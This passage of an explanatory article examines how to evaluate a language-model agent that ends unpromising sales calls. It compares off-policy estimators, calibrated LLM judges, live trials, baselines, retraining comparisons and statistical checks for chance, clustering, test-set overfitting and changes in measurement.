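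V(DR) = (1/n) × sum over calls of { [sum over actions b of π(b|x) × q(x,b)] + [π(a|x) ÷ π₀(a|x)] × [r − q(x,a)] }

If the model predicts a 10% success rate after a request for a bill, the prediction part of the estimate is 10%. On the 200 calls where staff asked for a bill, the model predicted 20 sales, but there were 16. The correction is 5 × (−4) ÷ 1,000, or −2 percentage points, so the estimate is again 8%. With enough data, this estimator gives the right answer if either the weights or the model is correct. But if staff never took the new policy's actions, there are no outcomes for correcting the model's predictions about them.

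One approach is to predict the missing outcomes. *APRIL* (Mandyam, Limaye and colleagues, 2025) did this with hospital records of potassium and sodium treatment, using a language model to predict what a patient's blood test would have shown after a different dose. The added predictions improved the estimates in most cases, with diminishing returns. Mandyam and colleagues chose these treatments partly because patients respond to them fairly predictably. It is probably harder to predict how a stranger on the phone will answer a different question.

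### Why long conversations defeat the weights

A policy that speaks throughout a call makes a choice at every turn, and the call's weight is the product of the ratios from each turn. Suppose staff pick each of two lines half the time at each of 10 turns, and the new policy always picks the first. The ratio is 2 at every turn where staff picked the first line, so a call where they picked it all 10 times has a weight of 2¹⁰, or 1,024.

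Only about one call in 1,024 would match, so a campaign the size of the second one, with 8,334 recorded calls, would contain about eight matching calls. If 4.9% of them succeed, there is roughly a two-thirds chance that none of the eight is a sale, which would make the estimated success rate zero. A single sale would raise the estimate to 12%, so the recorded calls provide almost no information about this policy.

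Language models make the problem worse because they choose every token (a word or piece of a word). If the ratio is only 1.02 on each of 350 tokens, the product is also more than 1,000.

A common check is the effective sample size, which is (sum of weights)² ÷ (sum of squared weights). If 1,000 calls each have a weight of 1 and one more has a weight of 1,024, the effective sample size is only about four. A low value is a warning, but a recent comparison of evaluation methods found that a high value can be misleading.

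### Fresh answers and a calibrated judge

Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, compared 13 estimators on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people chat with anonymous language models. They generated answers from five policies:

- a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, which played the part of the old policy
- the same model with a different random seed
- a larger Llama model
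- the original model with a different system prompt
- a deliberately unhelpful version

GPT-5 scored every answer, and the researchers treated its scores as the truth. A model about 16 times cheaper served as the everyday judge.

Inverse-propensity weighting, in a version that divides by the sum of the weights, ranked pairs of policies correctly only 38% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. For the policies that really differed from the old one, the effective sample size was below 1% of the data. Smoothing the weights raised it above 80%, but accuracy reached only 47%. The old policy had rarely produced the kinds of answer that the new ones typically gave, and smoothing doesn't add those answers to the data.

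Even the weights were unreliable. The copy with a different seed should have had an effective sample size of 100% but had 26%.

The method that worked had each policy answer the prompts afresh, then used the cheap judge to score the answers and a small sample of GPT-5's scores to calibrate the judge's. This ordered 94% of pairs correctly, and the doubly robust version did no better. A sales policy can't easily produce fresh results this way, because a sales call needs a customer who replies, whereas a chatbot prompt is complete before the model answers. A simulated customer could fill in, but someone would have to show that it buys when real customers do.

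The part most relevant to a later campaign is the transport test. Let S be the cheap judge's score, Y the true one and f the calibration learned on the old policy. In each new setting, the evaluator collects some true scores and checks whether

average of [Y − f(S,X)] = 0

Three of the four new policies passed. The unhelpful one failed because the calibrated judge overrated it by an average of 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. Landesberg and Narayan recommend 50 to 200 true labels for each policy or period, which is too few for an outcome as rare as a sale. At a 5% success rate, an average over 200 calls has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points, so the test would usually miss a fall from 5% to 4%. The test can also miss errors that cancel out, for example if the judge overrates calls by new staff and underrates calls by returning staff.

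A change in the overall share of good outcomes also biases the calibrated estimate. In a separate experiment where about 51% of the test cases were positive, calibrating on a sample with 30% positives made the estimate 0.14 too low, and calibrating on one with 70% made it 0.14 too high. An older correction, based on how often the judge errs on positive and on negative cases, had an average bias below 0.007. It assumes that those error rates stay the same, which is plausible under label shift. The sales study's later buyers seem to have sounded different from the earlier ones, so neither method would be safe there without a check.

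### A small experiment and a simulator

Logs of real use have a further problem when people choose which model to use. Someone who likes short summaries may pick a terse model and also rate it highly. Jin and Syrgkanis (2026), in *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, proved that a small randomised experiment and a simulator are together enough to remove this bias. The simulator reruns any model on stored inputs to show what it would have written. The experiment assigns models at random and shows how people rate the outputs. For input x and model a, the value is

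value(x,a) = average of r*(x,M), with M drawn from the simulator

where r*(x,m) is the average rating in the experiment for output m on input x. The large log isn't needed to make the comparison valid, but it can make the estimates less noisy.

In one test, Jin and Syrgkanis used 20 models' summaries of 48 news articles. They measured regret, the average loss from recommending a model other than the best one for an article. With 2,000 logged ratings and 20 randomised ones, the method that used only the randomised ratings had a regret of 0.0170, compared with 0.0128 for the best method that used the log. With 200 randomised ratings, using those ratings alone did slightly better, at 0.0121 against 0.0128.

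The smaller gap may be noise, because the experiment-only method ignores the log, yet its regret with 20 randomised ratings changed to 0.0140 in the runs with a larger log. The log and the experiment were also both artificial samples from one pool of scored summaries.

The theorem places heavy demands on a later campaign:

- The experiment has to draw its inputs from the population of interest. An experiment on the first campaign's customers would not give the average value for the sub-brand's subscribers. At best it would give values for the inputs that both groups share.
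- People who supply the same input must rate the same output in the same way on average. Conditional shift breaks this.
- The simulator's outputs must resemble ones that the experiment has already scored.
- The model must respond once, without any back-and-forth. On a sales call, each line depends on the customer's earlier replies, and those depend on traits that the transcript may not reveal.

Jin and Syrgkanis themselves say that a live randomised evaluation should confirm any decision to deploy.

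### Matching answers by meaning

Xiang, Zhang and Cai (2026), in *OTROPE*, tried to rescue old human ratings without using token probabilities. They had rated answers from an old model and unrated answers from a new one. Their method first converts each prompt and answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then finds the weights w that make the old answers resemble the new ones as closely as possible. Closeness here comes from optimal transport, which measures the least total distance over which one set of points has to move to match another. The estimate is

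V = average prediction for the new answers + sum over old answers of w × (human rating − prediction)

This estimator has the doubly robust form, but it uses similarity of meaning instead of the probability ratio. Overlap is easier to achieve because two answers can be close in meaning even when they share almost no wording.

Xiang and colleagues estimated how often people would prefer a model's answer to an opponent's. For GPT-4 on Chatbot Arena data, their new method had an average error of 0.049, compared with 0.088 for a doubly robust estimator and 0.414 for plain weighting. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet on another benchmark, the error was 0.103 for the new method and 0.125 for the doubly robust estimator. That difference is small compared with the standard deviation of the new method's error, which was 0.077 over ten repeats. When they replaced the embeddings with word counts, the doubly robust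 estimator had the lower error in one of four comparisons and tied in another.

The method assumes that the old and new answers respond to the same distribution of prompts. Since the embeddings include the prompt, the weights might also correct for some covariate shift if the old data contain similar prompts, but they can't correct for changes in how people rate the same answer. The method also assumes that prediction errors vary smoothly with meaning, which would be false if a small change of wording lost a sale.

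The guarantee weakens quickly as the effective dimension of the embeddings, d, increases. In the worst case, the error shrinks like n^(−1/d), where n is the number of rated answers. With d = 10, halving the error could take 1,024 times as many ratings. The researchers leave multi-turn conversations to future work.

### What only a live trial can measure

A live trial would randomly assign salespeople to work with or without the agent and compare sales per paid hour. That comparison needs no formula for the value of freed time. It accounts for time spent on goodbyes and dialling, advice that staff ignore, and the quality of the additional calls. If the trial lasts long enough for habits to form, it also accounts for staff relying on the agent or trying to get around it. With suitable records, the firm could see whether customers complain more or cancel their mobile contracts.

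Randomising individual calls would be easier, but a salesperson who used the agent on some calls would carry habits from those calls into the others. The two groups also need separate lists of leads. On a shared list, the group with the agent would get through names faster and leave fewer for the other group, so its results could look better even if the campaign sold no more overall.

The agent could run silently in the trial's control group, recording when it would have quit. Those records would give a replay estimate for the same campaign and the same kind of staff. If that estimate differed from the trial's result by more than chance would produce, the difference would come from how people reacted and what they did with the freed time.

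The silent records would also remain useful because, in the group that uses the agent, nobody learns how a call would have ended once the agent has cut it short. Those calls don't show which buyers the agent turned away, and they provide no outcomes for training its successor.

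## What should the later result be compared with?

On the second campaign, the three-point agent would have raised expected sales by 16% over what the salespeople achieved. It therefore still works, though less well than on the first campaign's reserved calls, where its gain was 37%. Comparing the agent with the salespeople or with its own earlier result doesn't show how much the firm would gain by retraining it.

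| Compared with | Question | Answer for the three-point agent |
|---|---|---|
| Staff in the same campaign | Is using the agent better than not using it? | Yes, by 16% |
| Its own first-campaign score | Has its advantage shrunk? | Yes, from 37% |
| A simple rule | Is the language model worth having? | Better than hanging up at random; other rules untested |
| Best decisions in hindsight | How large could the gain possibly be? | About 70% |
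| Same model, re-tuned thresholds | Would new cut-offs recover some of the loss? | Untested |
| A retrained agent | What does the firm lose by not retraining? | Untested |

Manzoor and colleagues report the first two comparisons. The random and hindsight figures follow from their published totals, with one assumption about call lengths. Studies often leave unclear what they are trying to estimate. *An estimand framework to guide model and algorithm validation in predictive modelling* examined 90 publications on clinical prediction models and found that about a third of the quantities they set out to estimate were vaguely defined.

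### Staff in the same campaign

A manager deciding whether to switch on the agent should compare the agent with the staff who would otherwise decide alone. But staff change between campaigns, so the agent's gain over them can change even if its decisions don't.

In an invented example, 1,000 calls produce 50 sales. Successful calls last 630 seconds on average and failed ones 169, as in the first campaign. At the one-minute mark, the agent quits 665 of the failed calls and 10 of the successful ones. It keeps 80% of sales and saves 41% of the time, a gain of 21%. Suppose the staff then get better at ending hopeless calls, so that failed calls last only 120 seconds on average. The agent makes the same decisions but saves only 31% of the time, a gain of 11%.

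There is no sign that this happened in the second campaign, where the average call was as long as before. But the staff's sales per hour fell from 1.03 on the first campaign's reserved calls to 0.89 on the second campaign. On the study's assumptions, the agent would have raised these figures to 1.41 and 1.03. So even with the agent's help, the second campaign would only have matched the sales per hour that the first achieved without it. Reporting sales per hour next to the percentage gain is useful because a percentage can look good against a weak baseline.

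### A floor and a ceiling

Suppose a policy ignores the conversation and hangs up on a random share p of calls after t seconds. It keeps 1 − p of the sales. If the average call lasts D seconds, it saves p × (1 − t/D) of the time. The study's measure, the share of sales kept plus the share of time saved minus 1, then gives

expected sales gain = −p × t/D

Hanging up on a random half of calls after 5 seconds gives a gain of about −1%, and doing so after 30 seconds gives about −8%. Hanging up at random early in calls therefore gains roughly zero and, chance aside, never more than zero. A positive gain shows some skill at choosing which calls to end.

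The later result can also be compared with a random policy that frees as much time as the agent did. To free 217 hours on the second campaign by hanging up at 30 seconds, a random policy would have to end 56% of calls, so it would keep 44% of the sales. The agent kept 68%. On the reserved calls, the random policy would keep 36% and the agent kept 83%. The agent's advantage fell from 47 percentage points on the reserved calls to 24 on the second campaign, so about half of its skill by this measure remained.

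Other simple rules are harder to beat than random quitting, but the obvious ones are still weak. A fixed time limit does badly because successful calls are much longer than failed ones, so it cuts off a larger share of buyers than of other customers. A firm could instead end a call at one minute if the customer has said "no me interesa" ("I'm not interested"), the phrase that best predicts when salespeople give up. Among the reserved calls, only 7.4% of the failed ones contained it in the first minute. If those calls were of average length, the rule would save about 5 hours, or 4% of call time, even if it never lost a sale. The real saving is probably smaller, since salespeople already tend to stop when they hear the phrase. Running this rule on both campaigns would take little work and would show how much of the language model's lead over a keyword rule remained in the later one.

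The other extreme is a policy with perfect foresight, which quits every failed call at 30 seconds and keeps every sale. If successful calls averaged 630 seconds in both campaigns, this policy would gain about 67% on the reserved calls and 70% on the second campaign. The agent achieved 55% of this maximum gain on the reserved calls and 22% on the second campaign.

This makes it less likely that the fall happened because the second campaign had less time to save. But it doesn't show that a better agent was possible, because nobody can know at 30 seconds everything that the outcome later reveals. Buyers may have been harder to recognise in the second campaign.

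### What a freed hour has to earn

The break-even success rate for extra calls can also be expressed per hour, as sales lost divided by hours freed. A firm can compare this hourly figure with anything else its staff could do with the time.

| Test | Agent | Break-even sales per freed hour | Actual sales per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| First campaign, reserved calls | Two-point | 0.09 | 1.03 |
| First campaign, reserved calls | Three-point | 0.32 | 1.03 |
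| Second campaign | Two-point | 0.59 | 0.89 |
| Second campaign | Three-point | 0.60 | 0.89 |

On the second campaign, the three-point agent loses 130 sales and frees 217 hours, or 0.60 lost sales per hour freed. That is 1.7 hours freed for each lost sale, compared with 3.1 hours on the reserved calls. A firm that has run out of people to call can only save wages, so it benefits from the agent only if a sale is worth less than 1.7 hours of calling costs.

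### The same model with new thresholds

Adjusting the thresholds might recover some of the lost gain without changing the model. They still reflect the value of time in the first campaign, 0.000282 sales per second (0.055 ÷ 195), which fell by about 11% to 0.000250 (0.049 ÷ 196) in the later one. Suppose that at the 90-second mark a call will probably last another two minutes. Those two minutes are worth 3.4% of a sale at the old rate and 3.0% at the new one. Continuing the call is now worthwhile if the customer has a 3.2% chance of buying, but the old threshold would still end it.

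The old thresholds end calls only slightly too early, and another effect may cancel this error. If the success rate fell purely through label shift, the odds of a sale fell by about 11% for every transcript. A call that the frozen model rates at 3.4% would then have a 3.0% chance of a sale, which is the new break-even point, so the old thresholds would be about right. They end calls too early only when a call's chances didn't fall along with the average.

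A larger problem could arise if the model's probabilities went wrong by different amounts at different decision points. To check, the researchers could set aside 3,499 of the second campaign's calls, about 170 of them sales, and repeat the backward tuning method on them. This is the same number of calls they used to set the original thresholds. They could then score the same model with the old and new thresholds on the other 4,835 calls. A large improvement with the new thresholds would mean that the model still ranked calls well enough and the old thresholds were the problem.

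*External validation and updating of NTCP models for radiation pneumonitis* tested a frozen model that predicts lung inflammation after radiotherapy. The model's AUC, which measures how well it ranks patients by risk, was 0.708 on the original patients and 0.718 on 100 new ones. But it overstated the new patients' odds of inflammation by a factor of nearly three, so a fixed cut-off would have flagged too many. The evidence that the ranking held up is weak, because only 25 of the new patients had the condition and the confidence interval for the AUC ran from 0.58 to 0.83.

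*Development of risk models of incident hypertension using machine learning* is closer to a test of whether retraining is necessary. The existing Framingham risk model ranked people about as well as newly trained models, but its risk estimates were too high. At some decision thresholds, using it was worse than treating nobody. After a simple recalibration, its value for decisions came close to that of the best new model. It is unknown whether a similarly simple fix would restore a stopping agent's performance. The two-point agent lost many more sales and saved less time, which suggests that its ranking got worse too.

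### The cost of not retraining

The comparison that matters for maintenance is with a retrained agent:

cost of not retraining = retrained agent's gain − frozen agent's gain

Both agents must face the same later calls. The fall from the first campaign's score is a different quantity, because it adds this cost to any change in how difficult the calls are:

fall = (first-campaign gain − retrained agent's gain) + (retrained agent's gain − frozen agent's gain)

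The three-point agent's result fell by 21 points. If a retrained agent would have gained 30% on the second campaign, 7 of those points come from harder calls and 14 from not retraining. If it would have gained 40%, the second campaign was easier than the first, and not retraining lowered the agent's result by 24 points, which is more than the whole fall.

Both cases occur with simpler models. *Impact of correlation of predictors on discrimination of risk models* reports how risk models developed in one population performed in others. The model from population A had an AUC of 0.663 at home. Its results elsewhere, next to those of each population's own model, include:

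| Tested in population | Model from A | Population's own model | Cost of not refitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| G | 0.575 | 0.575 | 0 |
| J | 0.531 | 0.632 | 0.101 |
| H | 0.770 | 0.789 | 0.019 |

The score fell by 0.088 in G, but refitting would have recovered none of that loss. In H, refitting would have helped a little even though the score rose by more than 0.1. Someone who looked only at the change from 0.663 would have refitted for G but not for H.

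Machine-learning researchers have reached the same view about benchmarks. *WOODS* (2022), a benchmark for time-series data, warns that the usual gap between old and new scores can mislead because it doesn't show how much improvement is attainable. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of data sets with real-world shifts, recommends two comparisons that keep the test cases fixed. The "test-to-test" comparison uses a model trained only on data from the new setting, while "mixed-to-test" uses one trained on old and new data together. *Wild-Time* (2022), which covers shifts over time, compared models trained on all periods with models trained only on the past, testing both on the same later examples. The models trained on all periods did much better on every task, so the later examples were not just harder.

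A test-to-test comparison would be awkward for the sales study. *WILDS* notes that it is fair only if both models have equally large training sets. The original agent used 5,690 calls for training and 3,499 for thresholds, which is already more than the second campaign's 8,334 calls. A mixed comparator is more practical:

1. Split the second campaign's calls randomly into halves.
2. Replace 4,167 of the first campaign's training and validation calls with one half, so that the total stays the same.
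3. Train an agent on the mixture, set its thresholds, and score it and the frozen agent on the other half.
4. Swap the halves and repeat, so that every later call serves once as a test.

Keeping the total amount of data fixed prevents the new agent from winning just because it had more. Training and running the original agent cost $150, so money is not much of an obstacle.

The random split makes retraining look better than it would in practice, because the new agent trains on calls from the whole month, including the last week, whereas a real firm has none of the campaign's calls on the first day. If the firm wants to know whether to retrain after two weeks, it should train a new agent on those two weeks and compare it with the frozen agent on the rest of the month. The frozen agent would still handle the first two weeks, so retraining could recover only part of the month's loss.

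### Harder cases or a worse model

Researchers in clinical prediction have long faced the same ambiguity when they test a model at another hospital. The model's AUC, which they usually call the c-statistic, depends on the mix of patients as well as on the model. Vergouwe, Moons and Steyerberg (2010) proposed benchmark values to separate these two effects in *External validity of risk models*.

An invented sales example shows why the mix of calls matters. In one campaign, half of the calls have a 1% chance of success and the other half have a 10% chance. In a later campaign, the chances are 3% and 8%. A model that predicts each call's exact chance in both campaigns has an AUC of 0.72 in the first and 0.62 in the second. The average success rate is the same, but the later calls are more alike and so harder to rank.

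Nieboer, van der Ploeg and Steyerberg (2016), in *Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models*, explain two benchmarks:

- The model-based c-statistic is the score the model would get if its predictions were correct. Researchers take the predicted risk of each new patient, draw an artificial outcome with that probability, and score the model on the artificial outcomes. They repeat this at least 100 times.
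- The refitted c-statistic is the score after re-estimating the model's coefficients on the new patients.

They developed a model of death within six months of a brain injury on one trial, where its c-statistic was 0.71, and tested it on 14 other data sets. Three of them show how differently a score can be read:

| Data set | Frozen model | If its predictions were correct | Refitted |
|---|---|---|---|
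| SLIN | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| PHARMOS | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| HIT I | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.79 |

In SLIN, the patients were more alike and the model was about as good as it could be. In PHARMOS, the model's predictions were inaccurate, but refitting would have added only 0.02. HIT I is the most worrying case for anyone who monitors a single number, because the score hardly moved from 0.71, yet refitting would have added 0.07. The refitted score is somewhat too high because the model was refitted and tested on the same patients. This matters little with three predictors, but a fine-tuned language model could memorise its training calls, so a retrained agent needs separate test calls.

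The two benchmarks can also give different results. In one of Nieboer and colleagues' simulations, the new patients varied more but the predictor had a weaker effect. The frozen model scored 0.92 in both populations, although it would have scored 0.96 if its predictions had been right. Refitting left the score at 0.92, because a model with one predictor ranks patients in the same order whatever the size of the coefficient. But the frozen model's probabilities were wrong, and any decision threshold based on them would have been too.

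Debray, Vergouwe and colleagues (2015), in *A new framework to enhance the interpretation of external validation studies*, first measure how much the new cases differ from the original ones. They train a "membership model" to predict which sample a patient came from, using the predictors and the outcome. If its c-statistic is near 0.5, the samples are hard to tell apart. A larger difference between samples does not necessarily mean a lower score for the model being tested, as they found with a model for diagnosing blood clots in the leg. In a new sample very similar to the original (membership c-statistic 0.56), the diagnostic model's c-statistic fell from 0.79 to 0.76. In a more different sample, from hospital care (0.68), it rose to 0.85, partly because the patients' risks varied more widely.

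A membership model would have to be used carefully on sales transcripts, because it could identify the second campaign from the sub-brand's name in the opening line. That would not show whether buyers had become harder to recognise.

Debray and colleagues also choose how to update a model based on what has gone wrong. They adjust only the intercept if predictions are uniformly too high or too low, and rescale the predictions if they are too extreme or too cautious. They re-estimate individual coefficients only if the predictors' effects have changed. The equivalent for the stopping agent would be to re-tune the thresholds first, then retrain the model if that isn't enough.

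These benchmarks mostly concern ranking and calibration, while a firm cares about sales and hours. Riley, Archer and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*, a guide to external validation, accordingly include clinical usefulness as well as predictive performance. The model-based benchmark does carry over to the share of sales kept. Let p be the agent's estimate of the chance of a sale when it last read a call. If its estimates are right, then

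expected share of sales kept = 1 − (sum of p over the calls it quits) ÷ (sum of p over all calls)

The calculation needs only the agent's stored outputs. The researchers could first check it on the reserved calls, where the three-point agent kept 83% of sales. If the calculation gave about 68% for the second campaign, matching the actual result, the agent's own estimates would have implied the heavier losses, which would suggest that the calls were harder to tell apart. If it gave about 83%, the agent was wrong about who would buy. Even then, only a retrained agent could show whether the transcripts contained enough information to do better.

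## Which causes other than distribution shift can change the result?

The three-point agent's gain fell by 21 points between the first campaign's reserved calls and the second campaign. Different customers, conversations and staff may explain the whole drop, but a result can also fall because of chance, a first score that was too high, a change in how the firm recorded calls or sales, or a change in the model itself. A change in the human baseline can also affect the gain. Staff reactions do not affect a replay of finished calls.

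### Chance

Chance is the cheapest explanation to test. Wang (2026), in *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration*, a procedure for credit-risk models, puts it first, before any other cause. For the stopping agents, the published counts are enough for a rough answer. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true shares that are reasonably compatible with a count. The Wilson interval, which behaves well near 100%, gives these ranges for the share of sales kept:

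| Agent | First campaign, reserved calls | Second campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Two-point | 128 of 132: 97.0% (92.5% to 98.8%) | 328 of 405: 81.0% (76.9% to 84.5%) |
| Three-point | 110 of 132: 83.3% (76.1% to 88.7%) | 275 of 405: 67.9% (63.2% to 72.3%) |

The two intervals don't overlap for either agent. One can also ask how often chance would produce such a fall if the true share had stayed the same. For the three-point agent, the best estimate of a common share p is 385 of 537, or 71.7%. The difference between two samples of n₁ and n₂ sales then has a standard error of

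√[p(1 − p) × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂)] = √[0.717 × 0.283 × (1/132 + 1/405)] = 4.5 percentage points

The actual fall of 15.4 points is 3.4 standard errors, which chance would produce less than once in 1,000 comparisons. The two-point agent's fall is 4.5 standard errors. If sales are independent, chance does not explain the result.

### Several sales by one salesperson

Sales by one salesperson are not independent. Some salespeople spend the first minute on small talk, and the agent may mistake all of their buyers for people who won't buy. Others ask early who supplies the customer's electricity, and the agent may keep every sale they make. We therefore learn less about the agent from ten sales by one salesperson than from ten sales by ten salespeople.

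The usual correction is the design effect, the factor by which clustering multiplies the variance of an average:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of cases per salesperson, and ρ, the intraclass correlation, measures how alike one person's cases are. It is 0 if the agent's decision on one of their sales says nothing about its decisions on the rest, and 1 if the agent always keeps all of a person's sales or none. The standard error grows by the square root of the design effect. When some people have many more cases than others, m is larger than the plain average:

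m = mean + (variance ÷ mean)

Differences between salespeople can make the success rate much less certain than it would be if calls were independent. Salespeople on the first campaign made 147 calls each on average, with a standard deviation of 186, so m is 147 + 186²/147, or 382. Their recorded success rates had a standard deviation of 4.4 points. If about half of that, 2.3 points, reflects real differences between people, then ρ is 0.023² ÷ (0.055 × 0.945), or 0.01. Even this small correlation gives a design effect of 4.8, so the campaign's 11,627 calls provide only about as much information as 2,400 independent ones. The drop in the success rate from 5.5% to 4.9% would be about two standard errors if calls were independent, but correcting the first campaign alone reduces it to little more than one. The lower success rate may therefore be due more to which salespeople made the calls than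 to less willing customers.

Clustering affects the share of sales kept less, because that share depends only on sales, and most salespeople make few. The second campaign had 2.6 sales per salesperson. Manzoor and colleagues don't report how unevenly sales were spread among staff, but the more successful half made 116 of the 132 reserved sales, so m must be well above the average. With m = 10 and ρ = 0.1, both guesses, the design effect is 1.9. The three-point agent's fall then shrinks from 3.4 standard errors to 2.5, and the two-point agent's from 4.5 to 3.2. The three-point agent's fall would drop below the conventional limit of 1.96 standard errors only if ρ exceeded about 0.23. That would be strong clustering, though a few prolific salespeople with unusual openings could produce it.

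Anyone with the call records can avoid guessing m and ρ by using a bootstrap that resamples people instead of calls:

1. Sort the 201 people who worked on either campaign into three groups: 48 who worked only on the first, 31 who worked on both and 122 who worked only on the second.
2. From each group, draw as many people as it contains, at random and with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all. Take all of each person's test calls, from both campaigns if they worked on both.
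3. Recalculate the sales kept, the time saved and the gain for each campaign, and then the fall between them.
4. Repeat this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the falls is the confidence interval.

The bootstrap also gives an interval for the gain itself, which can't be calculated from the published counts. It preserves the link between sales kept and time saved, which vary together because cutting off a buyer loses a sale but frees ten minutes. It treats the agent as fixed, so it doesn't show how an agent trained on a different random half of the calls would have done.

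### A first score that was too high

A policy's result can fall on new data even if nothing has changed, because the first score was partly luck. This happens when people use the test set to make choices. Suppose a team trains ten variants of an agent that are all equally good, and each measured gain has a standard error of 3 points. If the errors are independent, the highest measured gain will be about 4.6 points (1.54 standard errors) above the true value on average. On fresh calls from the same campaign, that variant's measured gain would fall by about 4.6 points on average.

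In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) measured how much language models' test scores rise when hyperparameters are chosen on the test set instead of on separate validation data. They fine-tuned eight small pretrained models on three language tasks, trying 30 random configurations in each of 30 repeats. The configuration that did best on the test set scored 0.2 to 2.8 percentage points higher there than the one that did best on the validation data, depending on the model and task. In 19 of the 24 combinations of model and task, this difference was smaller than the standard deviation between repeats. They also ran the experiment on image models, and the advantage disappeared when they tested the chosen configurations on an independent set of images.

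These effects are small next to a fall of 21 points. Fregonara and colleagues caution that random search exploits a test set only weakly, and that people who adjust a model by hand after each result could inflate the score more. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) examines deliberate attacks on four language-model benchmarks. Even with only limited feedback from the leaderboard, the attackers inflated scores and produced false winners, meaning systems that came first on the test set but not on held-out data.

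A language model may also have seen the test questions during its original training. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reworded 100 questions from MMLU, a well-known multiple-choice exam for language models, so that they referred to their subject indirectly. Six models scored 7.0 points lower on average, and 19.8 points lower on the law questions. Some of that drop may be because the indirect wording is harder. Prior exposure matters less for the sales study, because GPT-4.1 is unlikely to have seen a telephone firm's private transcripts.

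Manzoor and colleagues avoided the largest risk by setting the thresholds on validation calls. But they scored two agents on the same 132 reserved sales and used the better one in their later analyses. Picking the better of two equally good agents raises the winner's measured score by about 0.56 standard errors on average if their errors are independent, and by less if they are tested on the same calls, so it probably added less than two points. The researchers also tested both agents on the second campaign. If selection had caused the fall, the winner's score should have fallen more, but the winning three-point agent fell by 21 points and the losing two-point agent by 23.

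### ImageNet's second test set

The best-known attempt to separate these causes is *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019). By 2019, researchers had spent almost ten years tuning image-recognition models on the same test images from ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two standard collections of labelled photographs. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets by following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy on the new sets was 11 to 14 percentage points lower for ImageNet and 3 to 15 points lower for CIFAR-10.

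Let S be the old test set and D the population it came from, S′ and D′ the new ones, and E a model's error rate. The change in error splits into three parts:

E(S) − E(S′) = [E(S) − E(D)] + [E(D) − E(D′)] + [E(D′) − E(S′)]

The first bracket is the adaptivity gap, which grows as people tune models to the old test set. The second is the distribution gap, a real difference between the populations. The third is the generalisation gap, the random variation from drawing this particular new sample.

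Recht and colleagues ruled out luck with confidence intervals. With 10,000 new images, the 95% interval for a model's accuracy extends at most one point either way. To separate the effect of tuning from the effect of a change in the images, they compared several models. If tuning had caused the drop, newer models, which had gone through more rounds of it, should have lost the most, but they lost the least. The best CIFAR-10 model fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, while a much older kind of model fell from 85.6% to 73.1%. On ImageNet, each point of progress on the old test set corresponded to 1.1 points on the new one. The researchers therefore attributed most of the drop to slightly harder images. When they kept only the easiest candidate images, accuracies returned almost exactly to their original levels.

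It was still unclear why the new images were harder. The original ImageNet team had kept images that most crowd workers agreed were correctly labelled. Recht and colleagues estimated this agreement rate for new candidates, using about ten workers per image, and chose images whose rates matched the old ones. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) found that this step introduced a bias, because a rate from ten workers is noisy. The new candidates came from an unfiltered pool with many poor images, so a candidate that scored 75% was more likely to be a worse image with a lucky score than a better one with an unlucky score. The old images had already passed a filter, so an old image with that score was more likely to be a better one with an unlucky score. The new images were therefore less clear, on average, than old images with the same score.

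Engstrom and colleagues supported this in two ways. First, they repeated the matching with five workers instead of ten. This added noise, and the gap in accuracy grew from 12 points to 14, as expected. Second, they had 40 workers judge every new image and a sample of the old ones. After they corrected for the bias, only 3.6 ± 1.5 of the original 11.7 points remained unexplained.

A firm could make the same mistake with staff. Suppose it wants a later test to use salespeople as good as those in the first campaign, so it picks newcomers whose success rate over their first 50 calls was 5.5%. If most newcomers are less skilled than that rate implies, many of those picked were lucky and will do worse on later calls. The frozen agent would then be tested with a less skilled group than the firm expected from the records. The sales study did not match salespeople this way, so it does not have this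 bias.

### Different ways of recording calls and sales

Engstrom and colleagues' remeasurement also shows how much a result can change when only the measurement method changes. Crowd workers selected the old ImageNet images 71% of the time in the earlier study and 85% of the time in the new one. The task was the same, but Engstrom and colleagues had screened the workers and changed the mix of images on each page.

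A stopping agent's measured performance depends on how both the transcript and the outcome are recorded. Manzoor and colleagues acknowledge that the agent may be sensitive to errors in speech recognition and in identifying who is speaking. They describe how the first campaign was transcribed, but not the second. A new version of the software could attribute "no me interesa" to the wrong person. The first campaign's transcripts also have a timestamp for each utterance. If a customer speaks from second 27 to second 33, whether those words appear in the 30-second transcript depends on a rule for handling timestamps, and a different rule would give the agent different text for the same call.

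To test this, the firm could take a few hundred recordings from each campaign, transcribe all of them with both systems, and count how many of the agent's decisions change. If the agent loses as many sales on the old recordings as on the new ones when both are transcribed with the new system, changes in the customers and salespeople did not cause the loss.

The definition of a sale can also change. In the first campaign, a sale meant that the customer confirmed an energy contract. Suppose the firm later stopped counting contracts that customers cancelled within a month, and this removed 40 of the second campaign's 405 sales. Hesitant buyers probably cancel more often and also sound less promising early on, so the three-point agent might have quit 30 of those 40 calls. It would then have kept 265 of 365 sales, or 73% instead of 68%, with the same decisions. Callbacks raise a similar problem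 because both data sets contain only first calls. If a customer asks to be called back and buys the next day, the result depends on whether the firm credits that sale to the first call.

Leaving out short calls matters less. The first campaign's data contain no call under 60 seconds, and the study doesn't give a minimum for the second. If the second campaign had contained another 2,000 failed calls of 40 seconds each, and the three-point agent had quit them all at 30 seconds, its share of time saved would have been 46.7% instead of 47.8%, and the campaign's success rate would have dropped from 4.9% to 3.9%. The share of sales kept would not have changed, because calls that short don't end in sales (the quickest sale in the first campaign took 79 seconds). So a different cut-off could make a campaign look much harder than it was, but it can't explain why the agents lost more buyers.

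### A hosted model that changes or disappears

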